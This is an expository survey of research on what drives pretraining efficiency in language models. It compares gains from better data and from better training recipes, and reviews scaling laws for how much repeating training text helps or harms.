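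More records of released models wouldn't isolate the effect of better data, because developers change their data, methods and compute together. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. It had new training data, a mixture-of-experts design (which uses only part of the network for each token) and further training to reason at length before answering. The comparison gives a single factor of about ten for all these changes combined. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or studying an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

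### The case that much of the gain is data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks have broadly similar designs. Anson Ho considers two explanations. One is that some innovations may save more compute in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments on architectures. The other is better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the gain.

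Ho credits the best version of this argument to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who wants forecasters to count data separately from compute and algorithms. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, released about two years later. The models have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's corpus was larger and included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge thinks the datasets explain almost all of the difference, and that matching Qwen3's performance with Llama 2's data would take orders of magnitude more compute.

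Some of that difference comes from ordinary scaling, because training a network of the same size on a larger corpus uses more compute. Millidge's estimate also assumes an unlimited supply of text like Llama 2's. If the supply were limited, perhaps no amount of compute would be enough.

Millidge also cites what developers pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and Anson Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much on data if it made little difference. But the spending can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because much of it goes on expert demonstrations and practice environments that may extend what the data covers. Developers also spend much more on compute than on data.

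Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attempts actual numbers. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
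| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Excluding the two hardware factors, which don't affect the number of arithmetic operations, the total gain is 40-fold. Data accounts for a factor of 8, which is a little over half of the total on a logarithmic scale and equals a gain of about 35% a year over seven years.

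This breakdown is a guess made to fit the total. Byrnes has no experience training language models and offers the four factors only as a plausible, untested story. Only the hardware factor is based on a published trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attribute the fall to algorithmic progress. That is seven times Byrnes's total for everything except cheaper hardware, although it is based on loss rather than test scores.

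One commenter thought Byrnes had underrated algorithms and listed about fifteen techniques from recent open models that the experiments behind the estimate had not covered. They include finer-grained mixtures of experts, attention that needs less memory, and Muon, an optimizer that may halve the required compute by itself. Byrnes then raised the estimated gain from learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the original transformer design, from 3–5x to about 10x. If algorithms also contributed 10x to the nanochat saving and the other factors stayed the same, data's contribution would drop from 8x to 4x.

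Some studies try to exclude models trained on a larger model's outputs, which are among the clearest cases of a gain from data, and still find very fast progress. Anson Ho questions whether these studies excluded all such models, because developers often don't disclose this kind of training.

The choice of test affects the case for data more than any of these objections does. Byrnes's factor of 8 applies to reasoning and knowledge questions, not to loss on general text. Millidge uses "high-quality data" to mean text that suits the tasks people measure, and expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forums. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between the most and least efficient models from the same developer widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that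 some developers had targeted mathematics. Anson Ho would reduce the estimates only slightly for this, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks, but cannot say by how much.

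## Experiments that swap datasets and training recipes

Beren Millidge, who argues that most recent progress comes from data, proposed testing this by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute each time. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, describes much the same experiment. The researcher chooses which data goes with which recipe, so the two don't change together as they do in released models.

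Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They found that six years of better data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and six years of better training recipes to using 3.7 times. Together, the two seem to be equivalent to about 15 times the compute, less than the 44 times expected if the gains multiplied.

### Changing only the data

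Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had already used half of this design in *DataComp-LM*, which varies only the data. They objected that researchers compared datasets using models with different architectures, settings and amounts of compute, so nobody could tell whether a dataset was better or had gone into a better training run. In their testbed, a participant picks one of five scales, from a network of 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. The participant then selects text from a common pool of raw web pages (240 trillion tokens in all) and trains the model with fixed code and settings. The model's results on 53 tests are the dataset's score.

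Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments this way. For ten curation methods, they compared scores at the smaller scales with scores for a 6.9-billion-parameter network trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.84 for the smallest networks and 0.98 for 2.8-billion-parameter networks. They also report that gains from better datasets are largely independent of the training settings. Small experiments can therefore rank datasets fairly well, but the compute multiplier for a dataset may still change with scale.

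The best-known compute figure from this work is less well controlled than the rest. Li and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model, trained mainly on their best dataset, performed about as well over the 53 tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times the compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 with its own recipe, and Li and colleagues also added mathematics and code, changed the data mixture near the end of training and averaged two versions of the network. The factor of 6.6 reflects all of these differences as well as the quality of the main dataset.

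Their mixing experiments show that even gains from different changes to the data don't simply add up, because the effect of adding a source depends on the corpus it joins. Adding Wikipedia, books, academic papers and similar sources to C4, an older web corpus, raised the average score on 22 core tests by 2.2 points. Adding the same sources to their best-filtered corpus lowered the score by 1.2 points.

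All these comparisons use test scores, because loss on a single set of text can't rank corpora fairly. A corpus that resembles the held-out text gets a lower loss whether or not it produces a better model. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training. Among models trained on the same corpus, the relationship between loss on one text and loss on another was almost the same for transformers, the standard design, and Mamba, a very different one. Switching the corpus shifted that relationship substantially, and even removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it slightly. Loss is therefore a reasonable way to compare recipes, but two models with equal loss on a sample of web text can differ at answering questions if they were trained on different corpora.

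*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. These losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. The faster drop could come from better methods or from training on more code of the same kind, and the losses alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

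### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one published recipe and one public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and differ in optimizer, normalization, activation functions, initialization and how word order is encoded. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger web corpus whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. They trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. The largest budget is half the smallest one in DataComp-LM and about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's.

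They scored the models with OLMES, a standard set of ten tests, nearly all of them simple multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and general knowledge. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) created the standard in *OLMES* because small choices in how to pose a question change the result. For example, two sources published scores of 60.2 and 78.6 for Llama 3 8B on the same science test. Small models often do badly with lettered options, so the standard also allows the evaluator to put each answer after the question and pick the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, usually with an adjustment such as one for length. The tests offer between two and five options, so random guessing would average about 33%.

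To get a multiplier from such scores, an analyst plots them against compute for an old corpus and a new one, using the same recipe, and measures the horizontal distance between the two curves. If reaching a given score takes 10¹⁹ operations with the old corpus and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ with the new one, the multiplier is 12. The analyst can also take the new corpus's score at 10¹⁹ operations and estimate the compute needed to match it with the old one, which usually means extending the old curve beyond the measured range. The two methods give the same multiplier only if the curves are parallel.

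Patel and Han estimate that, at 10¹⁹ operations, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. These estimates are close to Byrnes's guess of 8-fold for data and 5-fold for recipes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The experiment measures what better data is worth to a developer who has limited compute but enough text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. With 12 times the compute, the same ratio would require about 20 billion tokens, more than twice what OpenWebText contains. The factor of 12 is therefore the extra compute needed to make OpenWebText itself as good as UltraFineWeb only if repeating text works as well as having more of it.

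### Do the two multipliers combine?

If gains from data and recipes multiply, the total should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han estimate that improving both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold per year, with a range of 1.49 to 1.65. Over six years, this compounds to about 15-fold, with a range of 11 to 20. A 44-fold total would require a 1.88-fold gain per year, well above the estimated annual range.

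The shortfall seems inconsistent with another of their findings. They fitted a model in which each corpus and each recipe adds a fixed number of points to the score, whatever it is paired with, and this model explained 88% of the variance. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. But adding in points is equivalent to multiplying in compute only if the scores of all combinations rise along parallel straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

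An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose all combinations of corpus and recipe start from the same score at 10¹⁷ operations. With the old corpus and old recipe, the score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Scores for the other combinations rise faster, at rates chosen to make the separate multipliers 12 and 3.7.

| Combination | Points gained by 10¹⁹ | Operations needed to gain 10 points | Multiplier from matching the old score | Multiplier from matching the new score |
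|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, old recipe | 10.0 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| New data, old recipe | 21.7 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 12 | 221 |
| Old data, new recipe | 14.0 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| New data, new recipe | 25.7 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 17 | 1,370 |

The gains in score add exactly, with 11.7 points from the new data, 4.0 from the new recipe and 15.7 from both. But when the gain is measured as how much less compute the new combination needs to match the old score, the joint multiplier is 17, not the 44 expected from multiplying the separate savings. It is lower because the better combination's score climbs so steeply that it passes the old score at a very small budget, where there is little compute left for a further improvement to save. Extending the old line to the new scores gives multipliers that combine exactly, but they are enormous and belong to budgets that nobody in the example has tried.

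So the shape of the curves alone could account for most of the gap. Scores on these tests do tend to start from a common floor. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, using the same model designs and settings for each corpus, and scored them on the same ten tests. On three of the tests, small models gave almost no information about which corpus was better until compute passed a threshold, and a fourth test was barely informative even at their largest scale. These results don't show how closely the example resembles Patel and Han's actual curves.

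Data and recipes could also interact substantially even though an additive model explains 88% of the variance. Suppose new data adds 10 points with the old recipe, and the new recipe adds 4 points on old data but nothing on new data. An additive model still explains 94% of the variance in this two-by-two grid, because the effect of data is much larger than the interaction. The unexplained 12% in Patel and Han's results could be an interaction, noise or both. They ran several seeds (different random starting weights and data orders) to tighten their main estimates, but each cell of their grid is a single run, so the two can't be separated. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five kinds of change in a network of 51 million parameters, repeats every combination it selects, which makes it possible to separate them.

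Noise matters more for multipliers than for scores. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, the scores of billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, a 2-point error changes the multiplier by a factor of 2.5, which is close to the factor of 2.9 between 15 and 44.

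Different reference points may also contribute. The multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 compare 2025 with 2019, whereas a yearly growth rate describes the trend over the whole period, which needn't pass through the endpoints. Patel and Han's figures for two of the intermediate ingredients, the Pile corpus and the GPT-NeoX recipe, rely on extrapolated curves, which would affect a trend more than a comparison of endpoints. Their published grid is also for 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the two multipliers are for 10¹⁹.

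Data still contributes more than recipes when their gains overlap, but the separate multipliers can overstate both contributions. Suppose the joint gain is 15 and the separate multipliers, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes, both start from the 2019 baseline. Then adding the new data after the new recipe gives a gain of only 4.1, and adding the new recipe after the new data gives 1.25. The proposal on Manifund would split the joint gain with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each ingredient's contribution over both orders. This gives 7.0 for data and 2.2 for recipes, so data's share is 72% on a logarithmic scale, a little more than before. A forecaster who multiplies 12.0 by 3.7 would overstate the total gain threefold, and one who reads 12.0 as the value of new data to a developer with a modern recipe may be off by a similar factor.

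### What small training runs leave out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that six years of work on recipes hardly mattered. They argue that much of that work made larger training runs possible. As networks and computing clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Better normalization and initialization improve stability, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing one of the network's main operations, reduces memory use and speeds up training. These benefits don't show up in a run of 10¹⁹ operations that would have finished without them. They wouldn't show up in a compute multiplier even for a large run if the old recipe failed at that size, because there would be no old result to match.

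They also suspect that the data gain is smaller for large models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page it learns displaces something useful, while a large one may have room for both. Strict selection also leaves less text, which a developer with a great deal of compute would have to repeat dozens of times. In experiments, some filters do lose their advantage at high compute.

Magnusson and colleagues compared pairs of corpora by training models of 150 million parameters on them, and correctly predicted which corpus would be better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time. Training one of the smaller models takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than Patel and Han's largest budget. The 80% is an average over many pairs, some of them almost tied. OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb probably differ more than most pairs, so predictions for them are probably more reliable.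 Still, the figure covers only which corpus is better after a 45-fold increase in compute, and the size of the difference is much harder to predict.

The result also depends on the tests, which are fairly easy questions in English. The makers of recent web corpora often select for the explanatory writing that helps with such questions. The Pile, one of the newer corpora in the series, scored worse instead of better. It contains a lot of academic text and computer code, whose benefits may not show on these tests. A multiplier based on programming tests might rank the corpora differently.

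Patel and Han's experiment did not include synthetic data, although they note that the leading laboratories use it widely. They regard synthetic data as the main open question for the future. Much of the gain they measured came from extracting and selecting text from the web, which is hardly growing, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. They expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic text can't extend that stock, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

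### When the yardstick is loss

A second set of experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion, that a change of architecture explains most of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models. They trained small transformers, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs (an older design that processes text one token after another) to transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold.

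The larger gains appeared when they compared designs across scales. Loss fell faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grew with the budget. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the switch to transformers was worth 352-fold. A further 3.7-fold came from correcting how developers split compute between parameters and tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. With the remaining improvements, the total is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (The 3.7 and the 88% match two of Patel and Han's figures by coincidence.)

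These results conflict very little with Patel and Han's. Patel and Han's series starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list. The gain from the second item disappears at small scale. Their formula for the corrected split gives a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations but almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹. The two experiments roughly agree on the part of the history they both cover. Gundlach and colleagues found that four changes to the transformer since 2017 together saved a factor of 1.33, or 2.7 when they compared individual training curves instead of fitted ones. Patel and Han's 3.7 covers more changes, and both results are much smaller than the estimates from released models.

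Gundlach and colleagues also found that changes to a recipe save less together than the product of their separate savings. Multiplying the separate savings from those four changes gives 3.55 instead of the 1.33 they measured, and for the whole list it gives 21.7 instead of 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. The same reasoning could apply to an old corpus paired with a recipe tuned on newer text, though no one has tested that.

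Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and trained every network on C4. Their factor of up to 3 for better datasets comes from DataComp-LM, where by their reading most of the older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. They call the figure highly uncertain and leave it out of the 3,360. They also note that DataComp-LM's own best dataset and UltraFineWeb may be worth more, citing Patel and Han for UltraFineWeb.

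Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible source, along with better tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in their own extrapolation. Those errors could be large. An earlier version of their work explained 6,930-fold and left a gap of about 3. In the current version, changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by a quarter in either direction gives an explained total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves are held to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The unexplained factor could therefore be as large as 45, or there could be no gap at all.

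Readers nonetheless treated the remainder as a measurement of data. The person who shared Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong cited the work as evidence that most progress comes from better data, while a commenter pointed out that a naive reading would cap data's contribution at a factor of 3 over eleven years. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. Their measure of progress uses loss, not task performance, and how the two relate is poorly understood. The person who shared the essay then added a correction. Fogelson thinks many specific changes produce many specific differences in what models can do, and that "it's hard to count those up using the same units".

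## Experiments that repeat the same data

Patel and Han's twelvefold gain from better data holds for a developer who has only OpenWebText, the oldest corpus in their series, if repeated text works as well as fresh text. Experiments on repetition test that condition. They also measure most directly how much compute can substitute for new data, because an extra epoch takes as much compute as training on the same amount of fresh text but requires no new text.

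### The four-epoch finding

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the web corpus C4. In one set of runs, they fixed the network size and the number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter network trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same network trained once on 178 billion. They concluded that repeating data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data.

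By the refitted Chinchilla law, however, removing about a sixth of the training tokens would raise this network's loss by the same amount.

To predict the effect of more epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss:

D_eff = U · [1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs and R* is a fitted constant. The formula approximates a rule in which each epoch is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 75%, five epochs are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 times the corpus. The four repeated epochs contribute 2.05, so the average repeated token is worth about half a fresh one. The total never exceeds four times the corpus, however many epochs follow.

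The fitted value of R* was about 15, which means that each epoch keeps roughly 94% of the value of the previous one. Four epochs then provide effective data equal to 3.7 times the corpus, 16 epochs provide 10.5 times, and 64 epochs provide 15.8 times, close to the limit of 16. Going from 16 epochs to 64 quadruples the compute but increases the effective data by only about 50%.

Later fits of the same formula give different constants. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) got 7.8 from their own runs on FineWeb, a newer web corpus, and 24 when they refitted the published C4 runs. Unlimited repetition would be worth about 9 times the corpus in new data with the lower figure and 25 times with the higher.

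### Measuring the value of a repeated token

A formula fitted to many runs gives the value of a repeated token only indirectly. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured it by comparing each repeated run with two one-epoch runs of the same network. The same-data baseline trains once on the same unique tokens, so the difference in loss is the gain from the extra epochs. The same-compute baseline trains once on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run processed in total, so the difference is how much higher the loss is from repeating data instead of using new text.

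To express the gain in tokens, Chai and Xiong plot the network's one-epoch loss against the amount of fresh text. They then find U_eq, the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss as the repeated run. The token value is:

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

D is the total number of training tokens, R × U. The numerator is the number of fresh tokens that would have helped as much as the extra epochs did, and the denominator is the number of repeated tokens. A value of 1 means that repeated tokens were as useful as fresh ones, and 0 means that they were useless. Since η is an average over all the repeated tokens, the value for the last epoch alone is lower than η.

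Their main set of 175 runs combines five network sizes (23 million to 361 million parameters), seven training lengths (5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats) and 1 to 16 epochs. For the second epoch, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every training length. With more epochs, η depended heavily on training length. At eight epochs, it was still about 0.65 in runs with 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less in runs with 5.

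Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which η falls to one half, and fit it as:

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The measured count was four to five epochs for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 epochs for runs of 300 tokens per parameter. It hardly depended on network size.

Network size does matter when the corpus is fixed. In a separate set of runs, Chai and Xiong trained networks of different sizes on the same billion tokens. At four epochs, η was 0.81 for a network of 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one of a billion. The effective data was 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.4 billion tokens for the small network and 1 + 3 × 0.59 = 2.8 billion for the large one. Both networks processed 4 billion tokens, so repetition took 17% more compute for the small network and 44% more for the large one than reaching the same loss on fresh text.

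Both values of η rest on a curve drawn through only two one-epoch runs per network, at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens. With other assumed curve shapes, η ranges from 0.75 to 0.83 for the small network and from 0.51 to 0.63 for the large one, so it remains higher for the small network. Other estimates are much less certain. For a 59-million-parameter network trained twice on 25 billion tokens, η was 0.85, but an error of 0.002 in the loss could put it anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12, because the network had so much text that more of it barely changed the loss.

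The comparison with the same-compute baseline gave a simpler pattern. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (R − 1) · N / U

The extra loss from repeating data was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Bits per byte measures loss per unit of text instead of per token, and a difference of 0.01 is about 0.03 in the per-token loss that the Chinchilla law predicts. A run of four epochs with 20 total tokens per parameter has five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.01. This agrees with the finding that training for four epochs on the same data is nearly as good as training on new data.

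The same formula can be applied to Patel and Han's comparison. With 12 times the compute, the developer would train a network of about a billion parameters for 2.2 epochs on OpenWebText. That makes z about 0.14 and the extra loss about 0.002, close to the smallest difference Chai and Xiong can detect. So at that scale, using repeated text instead of fresh text would barely change the factor of 12.

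Earlier studies disagreed about whether repeating data harms larger networks sooner, and differences in z explain much of the disagreement. When the corpus is fixed, z grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the billion-token runs, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong instead gave every network 2.5 unique tokens of web text per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed close to 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

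The value of repeating data depends on the order of the repeats and the type of text, as well as the number of tokens. Repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of going through the whole corpus each time, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. After 16 epochs on computer code, a small network's loss was 0.16 above its lowest point, but after 16 epochs on books it had not risen.

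### When extra epochs do harm

The table shows the change in loss from its value after one epoch, in bits per byte, as three of Chai and Xiong's networks made more passes over the same billion tokens. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Parameters | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | −0.041 | −0.068 | −0.083 | −0.090 | −0.094 |
| 1 billion | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.068 | +0.019 | +0.191 |
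| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

The two larger networks gained more from a second epoch than the small one did, but by 16 epochs they had overfitted and were worse than if they had stopped after one.

This harm was also common in the main set of runs. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a one-epoch run on the same unique tokens, 21 ended with a higher loss. Most of those 21 had 16 epochs and at most 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, so the network had nearly as many parameters as there were tokens to memorise.

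An effective-data formula can't represent these runs. It treats repeated training as equivalent to training on some amount of fresh text between U and D, so the worst loss it can predict is that of a single epoch, where the repeated tokens add nothing. Allowing η to be negative would account for mild harm, but the worst runs did worse than a network of the same size trained on only 0.3 fresh tokens per parameter, the smallest amount Chai and Xiong tried. In their fits to all 175 runs, the effective-data form had a typical error of 13%, compared with 3% for a form that adds a penalty for repetition.

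Lovelace and colleagues had proposed such a cost a few months earlier. Their simplest law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

In this law, repeated tokens count in full as training data but incur an overfitting penalty of P multiplied by z, where P is a constant. Lovelace and colleagues tested the law on networks of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. It explained 95% of the variance in loss among the runs that repeated data, while the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues explained 58%. A version of the law with four fitted constants, in which the penalty rises faster than the number of extra epochs, explained 99%.

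In the four-constant version, extra training can reduce effective data, for example when a network of 250 million parameters trains on a corpus of 200 million tokens.

| Epochs | Penalty for finite text | Penalty for overfitting | Sum | Effective data (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 730 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 980 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 550 |

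Going from 8 epochs to 16 doubles the compute and almost halves the effective data.

The two laws also led to opposite advice about how to use compute on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than the size of the network, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger networks and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested both plans on 500 million tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. They got a perplexity of 17.7 by training 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs, as their own law recommended, compared with 19.3 from the older law's plan of 950 million parameters and seven epochs.

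They trace the disagreement to the constants in the older law. Muennighoff and colleagues took the Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, but those constants explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own one-epoch runs. Constants refitted to those runs explain 99%, and with them the older law also favours larger networks and fewer epochs. So part of the effect that the original fit attributed to repetition came from its errors in describing one-epoch training.

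The size of the overfitting penalty depends on the training recipe. Switching the corpus from FineWeb to its more strictly filtered educational subset changed P by only 5%, but stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut it by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that when such settings are kept fixed, using more compute can make the best available result worse. With 100 million unique tokens, the law of Lovelace and colleagues predicts that loss is lowest at around 10¹⁸ operations and then rises for a while as compute increases.

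Despite this, Baron and colleagues built their own law on Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. They compared it with similar extensions of two other laws, one from Qin and colleagues and one from *Practical Scaling Laws*, which also allows for overfitting. Their law fitted best on both their own runs and a separate published set.

### Does the value of repetition rise or fall with more text?

Qin and colleagues keep the effective-data formula but let R* vary with the size of the network and the number of unique tokens per parameter:

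R* = K · (U/N)^−0.42 · N^−0.41

R* is the most fresh text that repetition can stand in for, as a multiple of the corpus. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, it is about 4 for a network of 600 million parameters, the largest trained in the study. Extrapolation gives about 2 for 3 billion parameters and only about 0.6 for Chinchilla's size, where unlimited repetition would help less than doubling the corpus with fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues' constant of 15 would put the limit at 15 times the corpus.

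The exponent of −0.42 means that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter increase. Chai and Xiong found the opposite. The two teams' different definitions of tokens per parameter can't explain the conflict. Qin and colleagues count only fresh tokens, but the two measures are proportional for any given number of epochs.

Chai and Xiong suggest that part of the conflict comes from how each team obtained η. Qin and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their one-epoch runs and solved it for the value of η that reproduced each repeated run's loss. Any error in the fitted law becomes an error in η, and a much larger one where the loss curve is flat. In Chai and Xiong's own runs, η rose with tokens per parameter when they read it from measured one-epoch curves, but showed no consistent trend when they used Qin and colleagues' method.

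Qin and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and some of their inferred values exceed 1, which would make a repeated token better than a fresh one. Their law's typical error on one-epoch runs is about 4%, while Muennighoff and colleagues' largest network ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs than after one epoch of fresh data.

The other suggested cause is regularization. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and used values up to 1.6, whereas Chai and Xiong used none. Weight decay could plausibly reverse the trend because it reduces overfitting, which is worst at few tokens per parameter and lowers Chai and Xiong's η there. But neither team trained the same networks both with and without weight decay, so this explanation is untested. The test of the inference method is also incomplete, since it removed the rising trend but did not produce a falling one.

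The laws also differ on the effect of network size. For a fixed corpus, the two exponents in Qin and colleagues' formula almost cancel, so R* depends on the size of the corpus and hardly at all on the size of the network. With a billion unique tokens and four epochs, their formula gives η ≈ 0.88 at any network size, while Chai and Xiong measured a fall from 0.81 to 0.59. The confidence intervals on Qin and colleagues' exponents are wide enough that the cancellation could be an accident.

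The direction of the trend affects estimates of when text will run out. Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of 300 trillion tokens assumes that repetition multiplies the effective stock three- to fivefold. If Qin and colleagues' formula held for corpora of tens of trillions of tokens, repetition would increase the effective stock by only about a tenth. But such corpora are more than a thousand times larger than the largest they used, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest the opposite trend, at least for developers who train small networks on a lot of text.

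### Repeating only part of the corpus

Developers rarely repeat a whole corpus evenly. They may deliberately repeat the best sources, and web crawls contain unintended duplicates. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating a small part of the data could do disproportionate damage, which they expressed as a loss of effective parameters. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment and expressed the damage in units of compute.

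The networks had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on educational web pages. In every run with repeated data, 90% of the training tokens came from documents the network saw once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of documents it saw many times. Only the size of the pool and the number of repeats varied.

The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest network, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 150 times. With few repeats, the pool is large and the network still learns something from each document. With thousands of repeats, the pool is so small that memorising it interferes little with learning the rest. In between, the pool is large enough to distort what the network learns and repeated often enough for the network to memorise it. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with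 duplicated examples, so the peak doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

In its worst case, the 344-million-parameter network did only as well as a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute. The figure would have been about 90% if the repeated tokens had had no effect, so they damaged what the network learned from the other nine-tenths of its training. Replacing them with fresh text would have given a compute multiplier of 1.5. The worst case was milder for smaller networks, and the smallest matched a run without repetition that used 81% of the compute.

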